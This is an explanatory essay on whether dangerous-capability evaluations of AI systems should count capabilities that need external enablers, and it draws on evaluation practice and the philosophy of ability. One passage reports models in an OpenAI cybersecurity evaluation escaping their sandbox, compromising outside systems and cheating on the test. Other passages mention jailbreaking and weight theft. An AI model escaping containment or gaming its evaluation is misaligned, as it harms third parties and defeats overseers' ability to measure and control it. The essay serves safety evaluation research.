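# Whether dangerous-capability evaluations should count capabilities that need external enablers

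## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what is in dispute?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. AI developers, independent evaluators and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these tests on the most advanced systems. The results inform decisions about whether to release a system, to whom, and how heavily to guard it against theft.

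Lists of these harms overlap a good deal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation.

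Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so being impressive is not enough. The test is therefore partly a comparison between what a person achieves with an AI system and what the same person achieves without it. Evaluators call the improvement uplift. Musheno reports a study in which non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work itself. Those models are old by now. Still, the two results differ because carrying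 out a protocol takes materials, a laboratory bench and practical skill, which lie outside any AI system.

### From a score to a decision

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses test results to decide on safeguards. The process starts with threat modelling, setting out plausible ways an attacker could cause severe harm and asking what an AI would have to contribute. The evaluators then build a suite of tasks that stand in for those contributions and try to make the model score as highly as possible. They also set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards, and tie it to a measurable score on the suite.

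If the model scores below that mark, the developer can make what Shah and colleagues call an inability case, a structured argument that the system is safe without special safeguards because it cannot do the harmful thing. If the model reaches the mark, the developer has to add safeguards. Security safeguards include reducing the number of employees who can access the model's files on their own. Deployment safeguards include training the model to decline harmful requests, monitoring its use, and restricting it to vetted customers. A red team then attacks the safeguards to test whether they hold. The developer may also try to train the dangerous capability out of the model, though Shah and colleagues concede that this has so far proved technically elusive. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed that assessed risk should determine how a model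 is released, if at all, with options ranging from unrestricted deployment to no deployment.

The inability case is the delicate part of this procedure because it rests on a negative result. Casper and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A high score shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a low score may mean that the model cannot do it, that the testers gave up early, or that they did not give it a tool that someone else would have provided.

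### The model and the things around it

The model is the trained network, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training. On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text. The system is the model plus the prompts, data stores and software built around it. A chatbot, for example, is a system that might include a chat window, standing instructions and a content filter as well as the model.

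A tool is something the system can use for a particular job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an external calculator that improves a system's mathematics. A scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software that runs a model as an agent by giving it tools, memory and results. A simple scaffold might pass the model's code to a terminal, copy the error message back and ask for another attempt until the code works.

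An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to an AI system, such as internet access. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way. An office assistant with access to an email account might have permission to read messages and draft replies but not to send them, even though it has the technical means to do so. The EU code treats affordances as separate from capabilities, and CSET lists them among the sources of risk that providers must examine in addition to the model's capabilities.

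Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out what a model can do. It can be as simple as adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Anderljung and colleagues listed this technique in 2023, along with others such as further training on examples of the task and access to a calculator and a search engine. Evaluators will disagree about whether the search engine reveals what the model could already do or provides the capability itself.

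Propensity is a system's tendency to do some of the things it can do rather than others. For example, a chatbot that can criticise a bad plan may praise it instead. Casper and colleagues report that in April 2025 OpenAI's tests missed an excessive tendency of this kind in GPT-4o, which then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users. Capability evaluations mostly leave propensity to other tests and measure what the system could do if it, or the person using it, were determined to do it.

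An external enabler is anything outside the AI system that it needs to do a given thing: a tool, a permission, a user's help or a way of being deployed. This definition depends on what counts as "outside", and researchers draw that boundary in different places. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the tested system's identity (its architecture, parameters, name and version) from its operational context, which includes auxiliary tools, settings, the means of access and the computing budget. Anderljung and colleagues compared the model to a carpenter, whose overall capabilities vary with her tools, and described a combined "model-tool system" that can improve while the model inside it hardly changes. A terminal is therefore part of the context for Carro and colleagues, but part of the system being measured for Anderljung and colleagues.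 The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), the previous edition of the research agenda, uses a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons to show that how one classifies a safety technique also depends on what one counts as the system.

Some of the disagreement about enablers is about classification of this sort, and a clear definition would end it. The rest would remain however the terms were defined, because the answer has significant consequences when it determines whether a model meets a capability threshold.

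### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a lot of computer code, and the model can often find flaws in a program's source code that would let an attacker in. The developer offers it to the public as a chatbot with three restrictions: it has no internet access, it cannot run code, and a separate filter blocks requests to find exploitable flaws. The developer could lift these restrictions one at a time.

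| Restrictions lifted | What the system can do for an attacker | What is still out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing of use, since the filter stops the request | Even naming a flaw |
| Filter | Read code that a user pastes in and name suspected flaws | Checking whether a suspected flaw is real |
| Filter and code execution | Write an attack, run it against a local copy of the program, and correct it until it works | Any machine outside its own environment |
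| Filter, code execution and internet access | Find a live server that runs the program, and attack it | Servers whose defences are better than its skill |

The model has the same weights in all four rows. Most people would probably agree that in the second row it is capable of finding flaws, and many would say the same of the first, because they think the skill is still there but blocked by the filter. Whether the model is capable of breaking into a live server is a harder question. It clearly is in the last row, but people dispute whether it already was in the first, where the system could not even open a web page.

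The case is awkward for two reasons. First, the restrictions interact, so no single enabler accounts for the final attack. Internet access would have given an attacker nothing while the filter was still on. Second, the restrictions differ in kind, because code execution and internet access are means the system lacks, whereas the filter is an obstacle, and the corresponding enabler is a deployment without it. Someone could reasonably hold that removing an obstacle reveals a capability while adding a means creates one. Someone else could reply that there is no real difference between facing an obstacle and lacking a means.

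### Who supplies the enabler

The same terminal can reach the system by several routes, and the route makes a difference to who could stop it.

Evaluators supply enablers for the duration of a test, and these need not exist outside the laboratory. They may connect a terminal, switch off the filter, or use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safeguards that make it refuse. Casper and colleagues present such steps as a partial correction for ordinary tests' tendency to underestimate the worst case. Shah and colleagues likewise treat a capability evaluation as a misuse test with no mitigations in place, so the flaw-finding model would be tested with the filter off from the start.

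The deployer, which may be the developer or another company that builds a product on the model, decides what the public gets. It can keep all three restrictions at release and lift one in a software update six months later. The evaluation of the original product would then no longer describe what people are using, even though the model is the same.

Users can write prompts that get past a deployer's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Casper and colleagues cite a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in production. Users also bring resources of their own. Once past the safeguards, a person with a terminal can do by hand what a scaffold would have done, running the model's code and copying error messages back into the chat. CSIS describes a ladder on which every actor already has some rungs, in the form of expertise, money, materials or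 access, and AI adds others. The same model may therefore enable a well-equipped laboratory to reach a harmful outcome but leave a novice far short of it.

Someone who steals a model's weights can do more with it than any user can, because they can run it without the filter and connect whatever tools they like. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can do the same. Weights shared with a limited group can also quickly become public. Anderljung and colleagues report that after Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week.

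The last possible supplier is the system itself. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, gained internet access and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. They had acquired, without permission, an affordance that the test was designed to withhold. In the third row of the table, the flaw-finding model could do something similar, because it is good at finding flaws, can run code, and is separated from the internet only by more software.

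### Three answers

The dispute is over what the flaw-finding model is capable of when all three restrictions are on. Philosophers ask a closely related question, whether an agent can have an ability without the opportunity to use it. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes three kinds of capability by the affordances each assumes. For evaluations, there are three proposed answers.

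One answer is to count only what the system can do as deployed, which in this case is nothing useful to an attacker. Another is to count what it could do with enablers it lacks, which includes the attack on the live server. The third is to report capability only relative to stated conditions, so that each row of the table is a separate finding and none describes the model's capability independent of conditions.

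Suppose the developer has published a threshold, as several AI companies have, and promised stronger safeguards for any model that can attack live servers unaided. If only deployed capabilities count, the developer can release this model without those safeguards, but if capabilities that need missing enablers also count, it must add the safeguards first. If capability is always relative to conditions, the developer first has to say which conditions its promise covers.

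## Can an agent have an ability without the opportunity to use it?

A concert pianist spends a month on an island that has no piano. If someone asks her friends whether she can play Chopin's Prelude in E minor, they might say that she can, since she has known the piece for thirty years and would play it at once if a boat brought a piano. They might also say that she can't play it this month, because she has no piano.

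Yes and no both seem right, and philosophers reconcile them by distinguishing two kinds of ability. A pianist keeps her general ability to play wherever she goes, but she has the specific ability only when she has everything she needs to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), which credits the distinction to Tony Honoré (1964) and Alfred Mele (2003), illustrates it with a tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is on the service line with a racquet and a ball. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability, which comes from her training.

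A tennis player who is away from the court lacks an opportunity to play. J. L. Austin observed in 1956 that people use "can" sometimes for an ability, sometimes for an opportunity, and sometimes for both. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, repeats Austin's example of an opportunity without an ability, in which a tennis player has the chance to smash a lob but is no good at the smash. Kittle lists Anthony Kenny (1975) among the philosophers who hold that a specific ability consists of a general ability and an opportunity to exercise it. If they are right, an agent can have an ability without the opportunity to use it, because the general ability remains when the opportunity is gone.

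The sum doesn't always work, though. Most people cannot jump two metres into the air, but some of them could on a trampoline. While they are on it, they have the specific ability without the general one. John Maier (2015) proposed reversing the order of explanation, so that a general ability is a specific ability that someone has under a certain range of circumstances. The pianist has the specific ability to play wherever there is a working piano, while the jumper has the specific ability to jump two metres in very few places.

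In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) develops a related idea, that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible cases. This helps distinguish ability from luck. A person who rolls a six was able to roll one in a weak sense, but not reliably, because she would succeed in only a small proportion of possible throws. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which possible cases to consider and what proportion is enough.

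### Inside the agent and outside her

Kadri Vihvelin (2013) made a different distinction, between narrow and wide abilities. An agent's narrow abilities depend only on her internal makeup, so a perfect duplicate of her under the same laws of nature would have them too. Her wide abilities also depend on her surroundings.

Vihvelin kept the distinction between narrow and wide abilities separate from the one between general and specific abilities because someone can lack a narrow ability now and still have the general ability, if she has the narrow one at most other times. For example, a pianist under anaesthetic lacks the narrow ability to play but still has the general ability.

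| | General ability to play | Narrow ability to play now | Wide ability to play now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pianist at her piano | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pianist on the island | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pianist under anaesthetic, next to her piano | Yes | No | No |
| Child who has never had a lesson | No | No | No |

Neither the pianist on the island nor the pianist under anaesthetic can give a concert tonight. The one on the island needs only a piano, but the other has to wake up, which is a change in her.

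That difference underlies a broader contrast between natural potentialities and contingent opportunities. A natural potentiality is a power that a thing has through its own constitution and needs only ordinary conditions to exercise. It can be acquired, as the pianist's skill was, rather than innate. Her skill is now part of her constitution, and she keeps it on the island. A contingent opportunity, such as the piano, is an outside circumstance that lets a thing do something and that could be absent without any change in the thing.

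### Aristotle: earth, seed and man

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle argued against the Megarians, philosophers who held that a thing can act only while it is acting. If they were right, a builder would lose his skill whenever he stopped work and somehow regain it when he started again. People would go blind many times a day, whenever they stopped seeing. A man sitting down could never get up, because he would be incapable of standing until he was already standing.

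So a power can exist while nobody is exercising it. But in Theta 5, Aristotle seems to deny that it can exist when nobody could exercise it. He wrote that an agent has a power of this kind "when the passive object is present and is in a certain state", and otherwise will not be able to act. Taken at face value, this means that a pianist loses her power to play when someone takes the piano away.

His next remark allows a different reading. He said there is no need to add "if nothing external prevents it", because the power is only a power to act under certain conditions, and those conditions already rule out external hindrances. On this reading, the pianist's power is a power to play when there is a piano, and she still has all of it on the island. This fits better with the example of the builder, who keeps his art between jobs.

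In Theta 7, Aristotle asked when a thing is already potentially something else. Earth is not potentially a man. Seed is closer, but it must first enter something else and change there. It is potentially a man once its own internal principle will make it develop into one if nothing external hinders it. The source of change in a made thing is outside it, so Aristotle used a different condition for these. Materials are potentially a house if nothing in them prevents them from becoming one and nothing needs to be added, removed or changed before the builder begins. Earth is not yet potentially a statue, because it must first become brass.

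The criterion is where the change comes from, not how much change is needed. An embryo counts as potentially a man even though it needs years of development, because that development comes from within. Seed an hour before conception does not count, although it is only one event away.

Three people are not speaking French: a small child who has never heard the language, a fluent speaker who has nothing to say, and a fluent speaker who is gagged. Other people would have to change the child, over several years, before she could say a sentence. The silent speaker only has to want to speak. Aristotle gave desire this role because a trained person can produce contrary effects, as a doctor can cause health or disease, so something else has to determine which one occurs. The gagged speaker won't produce any French however much she wants to, but nothing in her has to change, and the gag is the kind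 of external hindrance that Theta 7 sets aside. By Aristotle's criterion, she therefore has the same ability as the silent speaker.

The pianist on the island is a slightly different case, because she lacks a means but faces no obstacle. The remark about the passive object covers her, though the remark about hindrances does not obviously do so. The passage about the passive object can be read in two ways.

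### A key and its lock

The contrast between natural potentiality and contingent opportunity assumes that we can separate what belongs to a thing from what belongs to its surroundings. McKitrick (2018) argues in *Real Potential* that some powers cannot be separated this way. She calls these dispositions extrinsic, meaning that two things exactly alike internally can differ in whether they have them. Her best-known example, from a 2003 paper, is a key's power to open a particular front door. If the owner replaces the lock, the key loses that power even though the key itself has not changed.

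McKitrick also gives the example of weight. An object that would register 100 pounds on a scale on Earth would register much less on the Moon. She suggests that the same may be true of living things. She imagines two perfectly identical frozen embryos, one in a fertility clinic with the staff and equipment to implant it, and the other in a remote place with neither. On her account, the one in the clinic may have a potential for rationality that the other lacks.

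If McKitrick is right, a thing can have a power partly because of circumstances outside it. The lock would then help give the key its power, as well as providing an opportunity to use it. We could no longer separate a thing's powers from its opportunities by checking which factors are inside the thing and which are outside it.

A defender of the contrast can reply with a distinction that Sydney Shoemaker made in *Causality and Properties* (1980), also using a key. The key has the power to open locks of a certain design, and it can lose that power only through a real change, such as a change of shape. Shoemaker called its power to open his front door a "mere-Cambridge" power. The key can lose this power without itself changing, just as a man can become an uncle because of something that happens to someone else. So the defender describes the key as having a general power to open locks of that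 design, and treats the fact that this door has such a lock as a contingent opportunity.

Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, reaches a similar conclusion. He defines a disposition by how an object would interact with another object under a certain condition, and he argues that this definition is simpler than McKitrick's and more consistent with the definition of "extrinsic" that she shares with David Lewis. He also appeals to the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions in a world that contained nothing else. McKitrick considers a world containing only an acorn, and points out that the acorn lacks the potential to become a tree if having that potential requires the right circumstances to occur somewhere. Much of the disagreement is about whether potential does require this. Someone who thinks that the solitary acorn is still a potential oak will find extrinsic powers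 unnecessary.

Redescription works well for keys because a lock's design is easy to state. It is harder with the potential to be President of the United States. McKitrick notes that being President depends on social and historical relations that extend well beyond the person. A defender could say that a certain senator has the power to win elections held under certain rules, before a certain electorate, in a certain decade, but that description is mostly about the country.

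Barbara Vetter offered an intermediate position in *Potentiality* (2015). On her view, things can have a potentiality jointly, as two people can together carry a piano that neither could lift alone. A key and a door jointly have the potentiality for the key to open the door. The key's own power to open that door is an extrinsic potentiality, which it has because it shares in the joint one. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis credits C. B. Martin with the related observation that dispositions often come in pairs whose owners produce a single response together. When salt dissolves in water, the same event manifests both the salt's solubility and the water's power to dissolve it.

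Joint potentiality raises the question of who has a power, and the answer affects whether the power is natural or depends on an opportunity. The power to carry a piano depends on an opportunity if it belongs to one of the carriers, because her partner is a circumstance outside her, but it is natural if it belongs to the pair, whose constitution includes both people's muscles. A defender of the contrast between natural and opportunity-dependent powers can accept this and insist only that people first settle who has the power. Each carrier can lift one end of a piano through her own strength, and whether anyone is at the other end remains a fact outside her. Vetter's account also gives the defender some support, because it explains extrinsic powers through potentialities that are intrinsic to a group of things taken together.

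### The power to acquire a power

The child who has never had a piano lesson can learn to play. She has what Vetter called an iterated potentiality, which is a potentiality to acquire a further potentiality. Iterated potentialities can form chains of any length. Before the child was born, for example, her grandparents had the potentiality to have a descendant who could learn to play. Vetter had good reason to allow long chains, because she was giving a theory of possibility. On her theory, something is possible if some object has an iterated potentiality for it, and plenty of possible things are many steps away from anything that exists.

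This account is much too generous about what a child can do at the piano. It threatens the contrast because it treats nearly every outside event that might one day give someone a skill as a condition for showing a potentiality she already has. Aristotle had a way to stop this chain of potentialities. He observed that people call a casket wooden, not earthen, even if wood itself comes from earth. Wood is potentially a casket in the full sense, whereas earth is potentially only the next thing in the series. A defender of the contrast can likewise say that the untaught child has a natural potentiality to learn the piano, but not yet one to play it. A teacher is then a contingent opportunity for learning, and a piano is one for playing.

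This answer leaves many people in between. A pupil who has had three years of lessons can play easy pieces but needs a month to learn a hard one. A professional who has not played for a decade may need an afternoon of practice. The pianist on the island might need ten minutes with the score of a piece she has never seen. All of them must change in some way before they can play the piece, though some of the changes are too small to be worth mentioning. Aristotle's criterion gives a clear result at the ends of this range, but in the middle someone has to decide how much change to overlook.

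The opposite mistake is to treat a change in the agent as a change in the agent's situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but can still teach others how. Some philosophers, who believe that knowing how to do something implies being able to do it, say that he keeps the ability in one sense, because he would succeed in some relevant circumstances that need not be the actual ones. If those circumstances include his having younger knees, these philosophers have made this mistake. To avoid it, a defender of the distinction between ability and opportunity has to hold the agent's present constitution fixed while varying everything around him.

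### Masks and finks

A failed attempt does not always show that a power is missing. A wine glass packed with internal supports will not break when struck, but it is still fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask, or an antidote, meaning something that stops a power from taking effect without removing it. McKitrick applies the idea to an acorn in fertile soil that is coated in hard plastic. The idea also applies to the gagged speaker.

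Masks mostly support the contrast, since they show clearly how an external condition can be missing while the potentiality is intact. But they also cause a difficulty for the natural view that a thing has a power if it would show it in the right circumstances with nothing interfering. As McKitrick points out, without an independent account of interference, this view amounts to saying that the thing will do it unless it doesn't.

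*Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) describes a pile of uranium above critical mass, with a safety mechanism that inserts boron rods if radioactivity increases. The rods absorb the radiation and prevent a chain reaction, but the uranium itself remains disposed to one. The example is convincing when applied to the uranium alone. An engineer asked about the whole reactor, including the rods, would reasonably say that it is designed to prevent a runaway reaction. The rods mask a power of the pile, but they are also part of the reactor. As with the piano carriers, the defender has to say which object they mean.

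Some obstacles are inside the agent however one draws the boundary. Kittle retells a case from Keith Lehrer about Larry, who has a pathological aversion to red candy. Someone offers him a bowl of red candies. He would succeed in taking one if he tried, but he cannot bring himself to try. Philosophers have used the case to attack the theory that an ability is what one would do if one tried, but it also raises a problem for the contrast between ability and opportunity. Larry's hands work and the bowl is in front of him, so he has every opportunity. His aversion stops him much as the gag does in the other case, but no one can simply remove it. A defender could say that Larry's constitution includes both a power and something that blocks it. That seems right, but it means that having a power through one's constitution doesn't guarantee that one can use it, even in perfect surroundings.

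Unlike a mask, a fink removes the power when the test begins. In the standard example, a wizard protects a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. McKitrick gives a biological example, in which the heat or radiation that would break up a DNA molecule also triggers mechanisms in the cell nucleus that maintain the molecule's structure. A fink can also add a power when the test begins. For example, a shy chameleon is green in the dark but blushes red before anyone can turn on the light and look at it. It would look red to an observer, although in the dark it is not disposed to look red.

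Finks are a problem because the test changes the thing's internal properties, so adding an opportunity may destroy or create the potentiality it was meant to reveal. Lewis's solution, as McKitrick reports it, is to ask what the internal property the thing has now would cause, together with the test, if the thing kept that property throughout. The glass then counts as fragile, and the chameleon does not count as disposed to look red. McKitrick objects that this solution assumes dispositions are intrinsic, and that it doesn't help with the packed glass, which keeps all its internal properties and still doesn't break. Only the second objection is serious for a defender of the contrast, who already believes that natural potentialities are intrinsic. Even if Lewis's solution handles finks, the defender needs some account of which conditions are ordinary, in order to exclude the packing.

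The same need arises when an unusual environment makes a thing behave as though it had a power that it lacks. A block of wood would not be fragile just because it shattered when dropped in Neptune's atmosphere. Michael Tooley (1972) imagined a kitten that would develop the characteristics of a person if injected with a special serum, and many people resist calling it a potential person. The obvious explanation is that Neptune's atmosphere and the serum are not ordinary conditions. But which conditions are ordinary changes over time and from place to place. McKitrick discusses a coma patient whose recovery depends on medical technology that may not exist yet, may be far away, or may cost more than anyone will pay. There is no obvious point between an undiscovered cure and one in the hospital pharmacy at which the treatment becomes an ordinary condition.

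### Nussbaum's three capabilities

Political philosophers are often concerned mainly with external conditions. Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen are founders of the capabilities approach, which assesses a society by what its members are able to do and be. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum distinguished three levels of capability. Basic capabilities, such as an infant's capacity to acquire language, are the innate equipment a person needs to develop more advanced ones. Internal capabilities are developed states of a person that are sufficient for an activity if external conditions allow it. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities together with suitable external conditions for exercising them.

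In these terms, the child who has never heard French has a basic capability, the gagged speaker has an internal one, and only the silent speaker has a combined capability to speak. Nussbaum's own examples are political. Citizens of a repressive state who have learned to think and argue about politics have the internal capability for political speech, but they lack the combined capability because the police will arrest them for speaking out.

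Nussbaum's list of what a just society owes its citizens is a list of combined capabilities, because a theory of justice has to specify what governments must do. If it required only internal capabilities, a government could satisfy it by educating everyone, even while banning every newspaper. External conditions such as laws, wages and police behaviour are also among the things governments control most directly, so leaving them out would excuse governments from the work they are best placed to do.

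Nussbaum thought the government should give people the choice to do the things on her list, without requiring them to do so. A person who fasts and a person who starves eat the same amount, but the one who fasts could eat if she chose to. Nussbaum therefore needed a notion of capability that includes the opportunity to act but not the act itself.

One could object that the absence of a censor is a property of a citizen's country, not of the citizen, and so should not count as part of her capability. Nussbaum can accept the point about properties, because she kept internal capabilities separate. She needed that distinction because a failure at each level calls for a different remedy. The child needs a school, for example, while the gagged citizen needs a change in the law. Nussbaum also admitted that the line between internal and combined capabilities is not sharp. People usually need favourable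 surroundings to develop a skill, and often they must practise the activity itself, so prolonged censorship will damage the internal capability too.

### Kind, degree or purpose

A difference in kind remains, though it is narrower than the original contrast. Once people agree which thing they are discussing and hold its present constitution fixed, they can usually tell whether a missing condition is inside or outside it. Vihvelin's duplicates provide the test. A duplicate of the pianist could sit down at a piano in Vienna tonight and play the prelude, but a duplicate of the untaught child could not. Extrinsic powers don't change this result, as long as one states the power in general terms, as Shoemaker did with the key. Joint powers and the uranium pile show that the result depends on where one draws the thing's boundary, but they don't rule out a result once someone has drawn it.

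The distinction between internal and external conditions is one of kind, so it does not measure differences of degree. If every piano in the world burned tomorrow, the pianist on the island would keep her narrow ability, but her friends would have much less reason to say that she can play. How many circumstances she would succeed in, how close they are and how hard they would be to bring about are all matters of degree, and Maier's and Jaster's accounts are built to reflect this. The amount of change that a rusty professional needs is also a matter of degree.

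Which abilities one should count depends on why one is asking. Kittle discusses Ann Whittle's example of Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair and watches a child drown in a lake. Anyone deciding whether to blame Ben should ask about his specific ability, which he lacked while tied up. A pool manager hiring a lifeguard should ask about his general ability, which the chair doesn't affect. A court deciding whether the person who tied him up wronged him needs both facts, because part of the wrong is taking away the opportunity to use a skill he had.

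Precaution is another purpose. Suppose a prison governor has to decide how closely to guard an expert lock-picker who has nothing in her cell to pick a lock with. He can truthfully say that she can't escape tonight. But his decision also covers next month, when a visitor or a careless guard might leave her a piece of wire, so he has reason to take her skill into account now. How much weight to give it depends on how likely she is to get the wire, which he can't learn by examining only her.

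## What does it mean to say that an AI system has a capability?

A company that says its model can write malware might mean that the model did so once, that it usually does so when asked, or that it would do so with the right software attached. Each claim needs different evidence. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed definitions of capability that distinguish these claims, but disagree about how much of a system's surroundings to take into account.

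### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. In their version, roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that a model has intentions.

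An evaluator first has to define what counts as doing X by choosing a set of test questions and a standard of success. This is easy for adding two-digit numbers, where the questions are pairs of numbers and success is giving the right sum. In other cases, an evaluator can choose the wrong questions. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Testing him on Yuan dynasty vases will show little about this unless the two kinds of vase are similar enough.

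If the questions are good, the obvious account is that a model can do X when it reliably answers them correctly under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people who build and test models use this account, but they reject it because success can be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised every vase in the test, or he might be sorting the vases by wear, which happens to match their age. They cite similar cases in language models. An early model called BERT did well at judging whether a conclusion followed from some premises, largely by using crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples that broke these rules. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs that they were using to test its reasoning.

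The "trying" condition is meant to exclude these cases. In full, a model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following reliably holds across the test questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at X, the model succeeds at X.

Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for whether an output is directed at X. The output should change when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters for X, and stay the same when she changes it in a way that doesn't. For example, a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer if she replaces 23 with 24, and the same answer if she asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to always output 57 will fail when she changes the number. One told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 will probably fail when she changes the wording, even if it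 first answered 57.

A model can pass this test and still get the sum wrong, and only failed attempts like this count against it. Harding and Sharadin propose that the evaluator discard every output that was not an attempt at X and score the rest. Suppose the flaw-finding model refuses 95 of 100 requests and finds a real flaw in each of the other five. It scores five out of five, because the refusals are discarded. Harding and Sharadin would want more evidence before trusting that score, because they warn against drawing conclusions about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions.

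They define "reliably" less precisely than "trying". It means success across a range of suitable questions, and they set no numerical threshold because the right one depends on the capability. For hate speech, they note, people may be concerned if the model produces it in any situation at all. Even with a threshold that low, the "trying" condition excludes a program that picks words at random. Such a program will eventually write anything, but its output doesn't depend on the question.

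Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the behavioural test has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. The test also can't distinguish between two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in every condition. Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators may sometimes have to examine a model's internal workings to find out what it is trying to do.

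### What a failure shows

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how it shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. A language model not trained to follow instructions may fail the same test because it can't answer in the required format, even if it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

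Harding and Sharadin use the distinction to explain what happens when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. Such training usually makes only small changes to the weights, and users can often bypass it with the right prompt. Harding and Sharadin conclude that, for most capabilities, the trained model would still succeed if it tried, but it tries much less often. In evaluators' terms, the training changes the model's propensity but not its capability.

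Their account has a problem if the training works so well that the model would never attempt hate speech, whatever anyone typed. Most people would say the training had removed the ability, but it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The example of Larry and his bowl of red candy raises the same problem for human ability. Harding and Sharadin's possible remedy would also require that some suitable action be practically available to the model, which they measure by how likely the model is to produce it. An output that had almost no chance of being produced under any conditions would then not count.

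### Are tools part of the conditions?

Harding and Sharadin define a language model very narrowly, as its parameters and architecture, which together specify a function from a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a score for each possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the method of choosing a token from the scores, content filters, documentation for plug-ins, retrieval of outside documents, and any external program that runs code the model writes. Carro and colleagues cite this account when they distinguish a system's identity from its operational context.

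So tool access is a background condition, and the definition requires only that the model succeed under some set of background conditions. An evaluator holds the weights, the architecture and the standard of success fixed, and may vary the rest. Taking a tool away therefore can't remove the capability, just as taking away a pianist's piano can't remove their general ability to play.

Harding and Sharadin also define a narrower, deployment-specific capability, which evaluators assess by holding fixed everything that users of a particular product can't change. For a chatbot on a website, users can usually change only the prompt. If a perfect content filter blocks every harmful answer, the model still has the general capability but lacks the deployment-specific one. They describe the filter as a mask, like the packing around the wine glass.

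A model can also have a capability in the deployment-specific sense that it lacks in the general sense. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who only handles vases that Kevin has memorised, he can detect forgeries in that job, even though he can't in general. A model that has memorised the answers to every question its customers will ask is in the same position.

Their account handles the filter well, but its implications for a calculator are less clear. Suppose a model that is bad at arithmetic passes each sum to a calculator and repeats the result. The final answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording, so the model passes the behavioural test, and it succeeds every time. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model itself can add six-digit numbers, and could do so before anyone attached the calculator.

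One way to resist this is to judge the model by its output before the calculator acts on it. By that standard, the model produces a correct request for a sum, but not the sum. Harding and Sharadin also allow for standards of success that examine a model's internal states. The other way is to treat the model and the calculator together as a new model. Harding and Sharadin favour this for complex arrangements that chain together many calls to a language model, though adding a calculator is a much simpler arrangement.

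The choice of boundary also affects what counts as an action. A line of code that connects to a server is only text until a program runs it, at which point it may be part of an attack. Without tools, the flaw-finding model may meet an evaluator's standard of "writes code that would break in", but it can't meet the standard of "breaks in".

Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary as largely a convention. They say that if evaluators hold some feature fixed in every evaluation of a model, it makes sense to treat that feature as part of the model. This fits current practice, since evaluators routinely vary prompts and tools but leave the weights alone. It also means the boundary can change when evaluators change their practice. If every evaluator attached the same terminal, the terminal would count as part of the model until somebody ran a test without it.

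### Absolute, contextual and reachable

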